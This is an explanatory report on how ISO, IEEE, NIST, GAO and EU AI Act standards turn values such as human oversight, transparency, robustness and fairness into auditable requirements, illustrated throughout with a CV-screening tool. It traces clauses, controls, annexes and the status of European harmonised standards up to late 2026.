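# How AI auditing standards address human oversight, transparency, robustness and other trustworthiness values

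## AI audits, standards and the values at issue

An AI audit is a structured, evidence-based check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Formal audits rely on written standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draw up by consensus. Trustworthiness values are qualities that people want AI systems to have for ethical reasons, such as human oversight (a person can overrule the system), fair treatment of groups, and robustness when conditions change. Standards treat these values unevenly. One standard may list human oversight as a goal, another may require a button that stops the system, and another may leave the subject out. Since auditors report on what their criteria cover, the content of a standard largely determines whether an audit can reveal that a value is missing in practice.

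### The parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that usually tests compliance with existing rules or guidelines. Suppose an employer uses software to score CVs, and a recruiter then decides whom to invite. The audit criterion is the requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence, for instance that a recruiter reads every low-scoring CV before a rejection goes out. The evidence might be the software's log, a sample of rejected applications and interviews with recruiters. If the log shows that nobody opened 30 of 200 sampled files, the auditor's finding is that practice does not meet the criterion. The auditor then draws a conclusion from all the findings together. The contents list in the free preview of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026)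 follows the same order, from collecting and verifying information to findings, conclusions and a report.

The criterion can come from a law or an international standard, but ISO also accepts an organisation's own policies, processes and plans, so an employer that writes an undemanding policy on CV screening can pass an audit against it. It also matters who does the audit. In a first-party audit, the employer's own staff examine the screening process. In a second-party audit, the employer examines an outside supplier, here the software company. In a third-party audit, an independent body does the work, often to grant a certificate or because a law requires it. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies seldom share the results. If an external audit starts only after the tool has gone live, harm can spread before anyone corrects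 it.

An audit establishes facts but does not by itself oblige anyone to change them. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares AI audits to accounting audits. An auditor may find that a firm's debts exceed its assets, and the firm may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit. Similarly, an auditor can determine whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted material, but legislators decide whether the law should permit this. The paper also insists that it must be possible to fail an audit, which is in some tension with the accounting comparison. If an auditor lets a firm quietly repair each defect and then reports a clean result, the public never learns that the firm had built an unsafe system.

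### Processes, systems and effects

An "AI audit" can mean an audit of an AI system or of the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two and illustrates both with a recruitment tool. In the system audit, the auditor examines the trained model, its training data, the servers and the cameras that record interviews. In the organisational audit, the auditor checks whether management has an AI policy and trains its staff, whether the human resources department follows its rules on when a person must decide in place of the tool, and whether the developers release only versions that exceed their accuracy threshold.

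Auditors can also look at what a system does to people once it is in use. ProPublica, an American news organisation, did this with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The reporters compared the scores with what the defendants later did, so they did not need the developer's procedures or source code. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's finding of bias against defendants of colour as an example of what an audit can reveal. For a CV-screening tool, an audit of effects would compare how often women and men, or older and younger applicants, are rejected.

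A good result on one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. Ema and colleagues point out that when technical obstacles prevent an audit of the system itself, the auditor can vouch only for the provider's internal controls, but the public may take the result as proof that the system is safe. Conversely, Manheim and colleagues argue that checking the finished model is not enough, because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that do not show in the model. Developers also retrain many systems after release, so the tool that rejects an applicant in June may differ from the one the auditor examined in January.

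### Three kinds of standard

The word "standard" is just as ambiguous. Manheim and colleagues note that auditing standards and standards for audits are different things, and that neither necessarily implies regulation. They do not define either term, but their accounting example suggests a distinction between rules about what a sound company looks like and rules about how an accountant finds out its condition.

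Standards for AI systems tell a developer or an employer what to do, and so they supply an auditor's criteria. Some concern the product, while others are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes but not how a particular product behaves. Standards for how audits are done, such as ISO 19011, set out principles like independence and reliance on evidence, along with the steps from planning to follow-up. Standards for auditors deal with competence and impartiality, though ISO 19011 also has a chapter on competence. In its summary of the standard's scope, ISO (2026) permits its use beyond management systems if the people in charge give special thought to the competence that the audit needs. For AI audits, Ema and colleagues list knowledge of auditing theory, the client's industry, IT, AI, ethics and law, and conclude that only a team is likely to have all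 of it.

"Auditing standard" in the broad sense covers all of these documents, but the effect of omitting a value depends on the type of document. A guide to conducting audits can leave out fairness without much loss, because the audit criteria come from elsewhere. If a standard for AI systems leaves it out, the auditor has no fairness criteria to check the system against.

### Which words bind, and on whom

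ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write standards to common drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021). In these rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organization must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. The rules also divide a document into normative text, which sets out its scope and provisions, and informative text, which helps readers to understand or use it. A company can therefore claim conformity if it meets the requirements in the normative text, even if it ignores an informative annex or a statement about human dignity in the introduction.

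ISO/IEC allow only requirements that can be verified objectively, and they prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This rule affects how standards can address ethical values. A drafter who wants to require "adequate human oversight", for example, has to specify something that an auditor can count, inspect or test. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", and the verifiability rule is a small example of that process.

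The rules also favour performance requirements over design requirements. ISO/IEC give the example of a table, for which "four wooden legs" is a design requirement and passing a test of stability and strength is a performance requirement. They concede that performance tests can be long and costly, and warn drafters against accidentally leaving out an important feature. For a CV tool, requiring an override button would be a design requirement. A performance requirement would be that recruiters notice the tool's mistakes, which is much harder to test.

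No one has to adopt a standard until a law or contract refers to it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, refers to standards in this way. For high-risk AI systems, it places duties on providers, who develop the systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission has asked European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which help companies comply with an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference of such a standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppliers of CV tools will therefore have a strong reason to follow these standards, and the drafters' interpretation of "oversight"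 will have more influence than it would in an ordinary recommendation.

These standards came late. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The original starting date for recruitment tools was 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from:

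- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before these duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If a CV tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, private employers could therefore use it for years without the tool meeting these duties. The European Union set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

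### Seven requirements as a yardstick

To compare standards one needs a list of values from outside them. The usual European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission and published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. Verma and colleagues list its seven requirements, which the group's own texts explain in more detail:

1. human agency and oversight, which includes people's freedom to make their own decisions
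2. technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attacks
3. privacy and data governance, including the quality of the data
4. transparency, such as explaining how a system reached a decision
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
6. societal and environmental well-being, from effects on jobs to energy use
7. accountability, including redress for people who suffer harm

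In 2020 the group turned the same seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Human oversight here means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Transparency means making information about the system available to the people who use it, check it or are affected by it. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change.

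Comparing an audit's values with the expert group's list by name alone can mislead. Ema and colleagues give fairness, transparency, safety, security and privacy as examples of what an AI audit might have to prove. They do not include human oversight, but in their recruitment case the auditor checks that a member of staff decides by hand whenever the tool cannot reach a decision. A reader who searched only for the word "oversight" would miss this control. Transparency appears in both lists, but its meaning differs. Ema and colleagues ask whether an auditor can reproduce the outputs and get an explanation of the training data, while the expert group also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. A tool could therefore fully meet Ema and colleagues' test of transparency even if applicants did not know that software had scored them.

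### Four forms a value can take

A drafter can name a value as a goal, define it as a property, turn it into a required control, or measure it against a threshold. The wordings below illustrate these options for the CV tool and are not quoted from any standard.

| Form | Human oversight of a CV-screening tool | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The employer upholds human oversight in recruitment. | A policy, and signs that managers take it seriously |
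| Property | Recruiters can understand a score, disregard it and stop the tool. | A demonstration; interviews with recruiters |
| Control | A recruiter shall review each rejection before it goes out and record the reason. | Logs and a sample of records |
| Threshold | In a test, recruiters shall correct at least 90% of the tool's wrongful rejections. | The test design and its results |

The first wording makes oversight an explicit value by naming it as a goal in its own right. The control and the threshold make it an operationalised value, which an auditor can check. The definition falls between the two, since it states what oversight consists of but not how to prove that an employer has it. Drafters often combine the forms, with a goal in the introduction, a definition near the front and controls further on. Placement then matters as much as wording, because a control under "shall" is more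 binding than a goal in informative text.

The goal and the control have different weaknesses. An employer can meet the goal with just a page on its website, although the goal also covers situations that no drafter foresaw, such as a new feature that rejects applicants overnight. An employer that sends rejections with no review at all fails the control, but a recruiter can satisfy it by clicking through three hundred rejections in a morning and entering "not suitable" each time.

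The threshold comes closest to what applicants care about, but someone has to choose the number, and a 90% threshold still lets one in ten wrongful rejections stand. Manheim and colleagues add that a numerical limit tends to become a target. Where compliance costs money, a firm has an incentive to get as close to the limit as it can without crossing it. For some values, even the choice of measure is contentious. Ema and colleagues observe that the two main technical measures of fairness, one for individuals and one for groups, are not meant to be achieved together, so a drafter who sets a threshold for one is choosing it over the other.

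### Evidence on the forms

A close reading of the standards shows which checks they require and which they omit. Empirical evidence is also needed to determine whether employers comply and whether any of these wordings helps applicants when they do.

Experiments can isolate the effect of explaining an AI hiring tool's scores. Researchers can show the explanation to some recruiters, withhold it from others, and count how many of the tool's errors each group catches. However, volunteers in a one-hour task may behave differently from staff with a quota to fill.

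Case reports come from teams that have worked through a checklist on a real project. They record which questions the team could answer and which led to a design change. Teams that volunteer and publish are probably more conscientious than most, and the reports seldom include a comparison group that did not use the checklist.

Published audits show what auditors do under an actual rule, for clients who may be paying them. The information in these audits depends on the rule's criteria. If a rule requires only the rates at which a tool selects men and women, the auditor will report those rates, and readers will not learn whether recruiters ever overruled the tool.

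## What international auditing and management standards say about each value

International standards for AI audits contain few requirements that a system be fair, transparent or robust. ISO 19011, the general guide for auditors, lists ethical principles, but they govern the auditor's conduct. ISO/IEC 42001, which organisations can be certified against, requires them to set objectives, assess how their AI systems affect people, and keep records. It lists fairness, transparency and robustness as optional objectives and mentions human oversight only in its guidance on the controls. Documents from the United States government and the engineers' association IEEE are designed differently.

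### Principles for the auditor

The seven principles in ISO's 2026 guide are integrity, fair presentation, due professional care, confidentiality, independence, an evidence-based approach and a risk-based approach. An auditor with integrity works impartially and takes on only work they are competent to do. Fair presentation means reporting truthfully and accurately, including any significant obstacles during the audit and any unresolved disagreements with the audited organisation. ISO's comparison of the 2018 and 2026 editions shows some small changes of substance. The 2018 edition tied an auditor's care to the importance of the task, whereas the 2026 edition calls for due care regardless of importance. Confidentiality used to mean the security of information and now also covers its privacy.

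Auditing principles overlap with trustworthiness values mostly in wording. An auditor can give a fair presentation of a CV-screening tool that treats older applicants unfairly. Independence protects the audit's conclusions from the auditor's own interests, but has no bearing on whether a recruiter can overrule the software. Confidentiality may even conflict with transparency, because an auditor who finds a defect in the tool owes the employer discretion, so the rejected applicants may never hear of it.

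The principles are guidance, worded with "should", and ISO intends them to lead auditors who work separately to similar conclusions in similar circumstances. But two careful auditors who check an employer's undemanding policy will both miss what the policy leaves out. The risk-based approach in the 2018 edition also directed audits towards matters that are significant for the audit client, meaning whoever requests the audit. For an internal audit of recruitment, the client is the employer, not the applicants.

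### Rules for certification bodies

A certification body audits an organisation's management system and issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for such bodies. Its introduction lists ethics among the special aspects of an AI management system, along with risk, data protection, data quality, security and the validation of algorithms. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement by the Estonian standards body EVS, also mentions transparency among the challenges the standard addresses.

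The requirements concern the certification body. Under ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025, it may not provide its clients with consulting on AI management systems, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they are called "inspections" or "assessments". Its staff may lecture on public courses if they keep to generic, publicly available information. During an audit, they may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

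The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a standard can turn an ethical value, in this case the auditor's independence, into checks. It lists services that a certifier shall not provide, and an outsider can look for them in the certifier's invoices. ISO 19011 recommends independence only in general terms.

The draft does less to address the trustworthiness values of the audited system. It requires knowledge in six areas: AI management systems in general, the relevant standards, legal obligations, AI terminology and methods, the client's sector, and the client's products and processes. The list does not include fairness, human oversight or any other trustworthiness value, and the certification body decides how deep the knowledge must be. Skill in testing for discrimination could fall under AI methods or the client's sector.

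ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate under it doesn't show that a CV tool works. ISO/IEC allow a separate product certification scheme to use the certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

### The requirements in clauses 4 to 10

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 unchanged. The introduction lists security, safety, fairness and transparency as examples of trustworthiness concerns that call for management processes, but the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 do not repeat the list.

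Clause 4, on the organisation's situation, requires the employer to determine which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, what they require, and which of those requirements the system will address. The definition of an interested party includes anyone affected by a decision, so job applicants qualify. But an employer could record that applicants expect fair treatment and still leave this expectation outside the management system. Every organisation must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and this is the only specific public concern that clause 4 names in a "shall" requirement.

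Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. It does not have to include any ethical principles, although the guidance in Annex B recommends principles to guide all the organisation's AI activities.

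Most of the substance is in clause 6, on planning. The organisation has to:

1. set risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks;
2. assess AI risks, including their consequences for individuals and societies;
3. assess the consequences that each AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse can have for people, and consider the results in the risk assessment;
4. choose controls to treat the risks, and obtain management's approval of the plan and of the risks that remain;
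5. set AI objectives, which must be measurable if practicable, monitored and documented.

Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents, and clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and monitor whether its controls work. Clauses 9 and 10 require it to conduct internal audits, have top management review the system, and correct the causes of any nonconformity.

Step 3 is the closest the clauses come to protecting applicants. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, says this impact assessment is necessary when a system has high potential impact. The clause sets no such threshold, though Annex B lets an organisation define the circumstances that call for an assessment. Dhiman adds that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers the assessment in more detail, but more guidance may not settle the practical questions. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global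 AI Governance Overview*, analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and concluded that risk assessment frameworks have detailed structures but too little operational guidance.

If the employer's assessment shows that the CV tool rejects applicants over 50 far more often than equally qualified younger ones, the employer must document this result and consider it in its risk assessment. It then compares the risk with criteria it wrote itself, and its management may accept any risk that remains after treatment. An auditor can object if the employer skipped a step or if its decision contradicts its own policy. That policy must commit the employer to meeting applicable requirements, which include discrimination law. But no clause sets its own limit on unequal treatment, so where the law sets no clear limit, the employer uses its own criteria to decide what is acceptable.

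### The 38 controls

Annex A is normative and contains 38 controls in nine groups: policies (3), internal organisation (2), resources (5), impact assessment (4), the system's life cycle (9), data (5), information for interested parties (4), use (3), and relationships with suppliers and customers (3). Each control uses the word "shall", but an organisation may leave controls out and is bound only by those it includes. It first works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify excluding a control on the ground that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

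None of the 38 mentions fairness, transparency, robustness or human oversight. The verb "document" appears in 25 of them. An auditor can easily check that a document exists, which helps explain this wording, but its existence is weak evidence about how applicants fare.

Annex A covers some values without naming them. One is transparency, the most cited principle in the 100 documents and websites from 29 countries examined in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022). The annex sets duties to give users the necessary information, supply technical documentation, and decide when the system should keep event logs. The organisation decides what information is "necessary", and in recruitment the user is the recruiter. Applicants come under a broader control, which requires the employer to determine and document its obligations to report information to interested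 parties. If no law obliges the employer to tell applicants that software scored them, it can meet this control without telling them. Another control is more useful to applicants because it requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts, and the guidance gives unfairness as an example.

The controls closest to robustness are those on verification, validation and monitoring. Each organisation chooses its own tests and criteria, so two suppliers of CV tools can both conform even if their tools perform quite differently. Another control addresses fairness by requiring an assessment of effects on individuals and groups. Its guidance lists eight areas of impact to consider, starting with fairness and ending with human rights.

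Accountability is an exception, because Annex A names it in the objectives of two groups of controls, internal organisation and relationships with third parties. Annex A also has a separate control that requires the organisation to assess and document effects on society. An auditor would check who is responsible for what and whether an assessment took place, but would not have to judge whether the effects are tolerable.

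### Values as optional objectives

The names missing from Annex A appear in Annex C. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), the page for the Australian edition, has a public table of contents that lists the annex's eleven objectives: accountability, AI expertise, availability and quality of training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. Human oversight is not among them. The closest entry is level of automation, which the annex lists separately as a risk source.

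Annex C is informative, so organisations can consider its objectives but are not required to adopt them. The objectives are not meant to be complete or to suit every organisation, and their descriptions are too thin to serve as audit criteria. Under fairness, for example, the Bureau of Indian Standards text states only that inappropriate automated decision-making can be unfair to persons or groups. The annex comes closer to defining robustness, which it describes as comparable performance on new data and on the data from training or typical operations, but it does not specify how similar the performance must be.

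The status of Annex B is less clear, because it is labelled "normative" but consists of advice worded almost entirely with "should". Clause 6 partly resolves this by requiring an organisation to consider the guidance when it implements its controls. The organisation may still depart from the guidance, and it need not justify doing so in the statement of applicability.

Once an organisation adopts an objective, however, Clause 6 obliges it to monitor that objective and to determine who is responsible and how to evaluate the results. In Annex B's example, an organisation that makes fairness an objective should build it into the system's specification, the choice and preparation of data, training and testing, and may require a particular tool or method for detecting unwanted bias. An employer that made fairness an objective but never compared rejection rates would have difficulty satisfying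 an auditor, whereas one that chose only security and reliability would not face that question in the same form.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations choose their values because it applies to organisations of any size in any sector, from defence to health, and a fixed list would fit some of them badly. The drawback is that organisations that chose different values can hold certificates that look the same. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) cites a report which found that ISO/IEC 42001, 42005 and 42006 do not directly address the requirements specific to EU law. A national edition such as the Slovenian Institute for Standardization's *Information technology* (2026) carries the prefix "EN", which marks ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard too, but the prefix alone gives no presumption of conformity.

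### Human oversight from policy to evidence

Human oversight appears repeatedly in Annex B, but not in the clauses, the controls or Annex C. The table traces it through the standard, and the last column applies each stage to an employer that uses a CV-screening tool it helped develop.

| Stage | Clause or control | Guidance on oversight in Annex B | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
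| Policy | Document an AI policy | None; it recommends general principles | The policy, and any promise that a recruiter decides |
| Roles | Define and allocate AI roles | Oversight is one of twelve areas that can need a role | Names of recruiters who may overrule the tool |
| Staff | Document people and their competences | Include roles related to oversight | Training records and interviews |
| Impact assessment | Document the results | Consider recording oversight tools and processes that prevent harm | The assessment, with the reasons for the chosen form of review |
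| Design | Define processes for responsible development | Include oversight requirements, especially if the system can affect people | The specification and tests of the override function |
| Information | Give users the necessary information | This can include how and when to override the system | The manual, and whether recruiters know what is in it |
| Use | Follow the intended uses and documentation | Reviewers can check outputs and have authority to override them | Logs and a sample of rejected applications |

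The guidance on use is the most concrete. It suggests having reviewers with the authority to override a decision, and recommends that the people who do the work understand the system's instructions and their own duties. It also suggests first considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. Following every suggestion would give an organisation a respectable system of oversight, but the guidance doesn't specify how often a reviewer should look, how long a review should take, or how many mistakes a reviewer should catch.

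The control on intended use gives auditors the strongest basis for checking human oversight. An organisation that has adopted it must use a system in line with its accompanying documentation. If the supplier's manual states that a recruiter must review every rejection, the employer must ensure this happens. Annex B makes the same connection when it refers to oversight "as required" by the instructions. The supplier can create a duty of oversight that the standard itself does not impose, although a supplier competing on speed has some reason to keep the manual vague.

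Evidence is harder to obtain than the table suggests. The control on event logs requires the organisation, at a minimum, to determine that logging is enabled while the system is in use. Annex B's examples of what a log can contain are the time of use, the data on which the system operated, and outputs outside the intended range. They do not include whether a person changed the outcome. Unless the employer decides to record this, an auditor may find a complete log of the tool's scores but no record of the recruiters' decisions.

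In the earlier example, a recruiter clicks through three hundred rejections in a morning. The auditor can record a nonconformity if the employer's policy promises a genuine review or the manual requires one. Otherwise, the auditor would have to argue from clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, under which the organisation monitors the effectiveness of its controls and considers corrective action when they miss their intended results. That argument works only if the employer wrote down what the review was supposed to achieve. The standard's definition of a control comes with a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

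### Other ways to write values into a framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Dhiman reports that it lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The first three are that the system is "valid and reliable", safe, and secure enough to withstand attacks and recover from them. The fourth pairs transparency with accountability, and the fifth is that people can explain and interpret the output. The last two are privacy protection and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

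Four functions organise the work: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Map function includes defined and documented processes for human oversight, although human oversight is not one of the seven characteristics.

The NIST framework is voluntary, describes outcomes without prescribing how to reach them, and leads to no certificate. An employer can adopt it and still neglect fairness without facing an auditor. Other rules can give it legal weight, however. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground for avoiding liability. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. NIST has also made its advice more specific since 2023. Its July 2024 profile for generative AI covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions.

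IEEE 7000-2021 requires a project team to elicit values from the people a system concerns, rank those values, and derive design requirements from them. For a CV tool, applicants might put a human reader first while the vendor's customers put speed first, and the team would have to record how it ranked the two. An auditor can then check whether the team consulted applicants and whether each highly ranked value led to a requirement. The auditor would have less basis for objecting to the ranking itself, so a careful project could still place oversight near the bottom. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to find out what interested parties expect, but it has no step for ranking their values.

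The companion standard IEEE 7001-2021 deliberately covers only transparency, which it grades by level and by stakeholder. A single requirement to be "transparent" would not account for the different information people need. An expert investigating a failure may need logs and design records, while a member of the public needs a plain account of what the system does. The same CV tool can therefore earn a high grade for one group and a low grade for another, and a buyer can specify the grade it needs for each. A high grade does not show whether the tool is fair or whether anyone can stop it.

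The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies, organised its 2021 framework around governance, data, performance and monitoring. It lists values as practices under these headings, with human supervision and bias under performance, for example, and transparency towards outsiders under governance. The framework supplies questions and audit procedures for each practice. It resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in its attention to process but has a separate practice for human supervision, so an auditor who follows the framework will examine it even if the agency's policy never mentions it.

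Proposals for auditing the developers of the most capable models use "level" in another sense. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. They name two values, safety and security. The level measures how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the developer is, so a developer could receive a damning report at the highest level.

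### The values compared

The table covers the four values that these documents treat most differently. "Optional" means the document offers the value as an objective or a topic to consider.

| Document | Human oversight | Transparency | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 19011 and ISO/IEC 42006 | No criterion for the audited system | No criterion for the audited system | No criterion for the audited system | No criterion for the audited system |
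| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses and controls | Not named | Not named; duties to inform and to keep logs | Not named; duties to test and monitor | Not named; duty to assess effects on people |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex B | Recommended at several stages | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex C | Not named | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| NIST framework | A process under the Map function, not a characteristic | Characteristic, joined with accountability | Closest to "valid and reliable" | Characteristic, with management of harmful bias |
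| IEEE 7000 | Depends on the project's ranking | Depends on the project's ranking | Depends on the project's ranking | Depends on the project's ranking |
| IEEE 7001 | Outside its scope | Graded by level and stakeholder | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| GAO framework | Practice under performance | Practice under governance | Covered through performance and monitoring | Practice under performance |

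## What the European standards for the AI Act require

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 largely chooses which values to pursue. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have less freedom, because the AI Act makes human oversight, transparency, robustness and other qualities legal requirements. The Act describes these requirements in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards with clauses that an auditor can check. By early December 2026 they had finished the standard on quality management, but those on risk, logging, human oversight and bias were still drafts.

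### The Commission's request

The AI Act is part of EU product safety law, in which legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical solutions open. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the quality management standard, lists the essential requirements for high-risk systems under seven headings ("prEN" marks a draft European standard, "EN" an adopted one):

1. a risk management system
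2. data and data governance
3. technical documentation
4. record-keeping
5. transparency and information for deployers
6. human oversight
7. accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The expert group's list also has seven entries, but they differ from the Act's. Fairness, accountability and the environment are not among the Act's headings, and the Act addresses bias through its rules on data.

The Commission orders standards for these requirements by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) covered much the same subjects while the Act was still a proposal. The first formal request, the European Commission's *M/593* (2023), followed in May 2023, a year before legislators adopted the Act. Drafters worked from it for two years, until June 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025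 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it with a request that refers to the final law and concentrates on high-risk systems.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, writes the drafts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a working group settles a text and the Commission reviews it. The national standards bodies then hold an enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote.

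A draft can fail its vote, as the one on quality management did. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and too few national members voted in favour, both by number and by the population they represent. CEN and CENELEC had just adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*. Digital Policy Alert also records that the Commission's decision citing the standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard became the first to give a presumption of conformity with part of the AI Act.

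### How one framework became several standards

The committee first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an entry point whose general requirements would lead readers to more detailed standards on robustness, data, transparency, human oversight and other subjects. One aim was to clarify who has to meet which requirement, and when in a system's life cycle. The committee circulated a working draft on 12 November 2024 and gave national experts four weeks to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

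By October 2025 the framework had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a March listing by the Serbian standards body, shows a new Part 3 that covers both transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. In February, Part 2 was still the draft on accuracy and robustness. The data sheet doesn't list that draft, but it includes only major standards.

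The division lets work on each subject proceed at its own pace, but providers no longer have a single starting point. The committee is preparing a technical report on how the standards fit together. In the meantime, cross-references between the standards don't always match their current contents. The May 2026 draft on risk management still refers to a Part 1 on "logging, transparency and human oversight", although Part 1 by then covered only logging.

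Several catalogue pages give the stage of each draft. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers logging, and its *Artificial intelligence* covers cybersecurity. The German standards body DIN gives its comment periods for human oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and for risk in its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject (Article of the Act) | Standard | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
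| Quality management (17) | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Datasets (10) | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias (10) | prEN 18283 | Open for public comment since October 2026 |
| Logging (12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency (13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
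| Human oversight (14) | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | In February 2026, about to go to the Commission for review |
| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |

CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for recruitment tools begin. If the Commission again takes three months to cite it, suppliers of these tools will have about three months to work with a standard that gives them legal protection. A supplier that wants to be ready earlier has to build from drafts or official guidance. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers interim recommendations.

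### Quality as legal compliance

EN 18286 applies to providers, such as the company that supplies a CV tool, and not to an employer that only uses one. The full October 2025 draft is public, but the committee revised it after the failed vote, so the published standard may differ from it in places.

In ordinary quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The CEN-CENELEC draft deliberately departs from this and defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note adds that this includes the legal protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A CV-screening tool that satisfies employers therefore lacks quality if it breaks the Act. But applicants' interests count only as far as the law protects them. If no law entitles applicants to have a human read their CVs, a tool that doesn't provide for this can still have quality in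 this sense.

The draft's main contribution is a procedure for turning a legal requirement into something an auditor can check. For human oversight of a CV tool, it could work as follows (the tool's features and the numbers are invented):

1. The supplier identifies the legal requirement, in this case that people can oversee the tool effectively.
2. It chooses a way to comply. It can use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard or a solution of its own. With either of the last two, it has to justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement.
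3. It translates the law into requirements for the system, which must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable and must not conflict. One might be that a recruiter can reverse any rejection before the applicant receives it.
4. It writes a specification and a test plan with numerical limits or other verifiable measures. The tool might hold rejections for 24 hours, and the test might require recruiters to reverse 50 out of 50 successfully.
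5. It keeps the results for auditors and public authorities.

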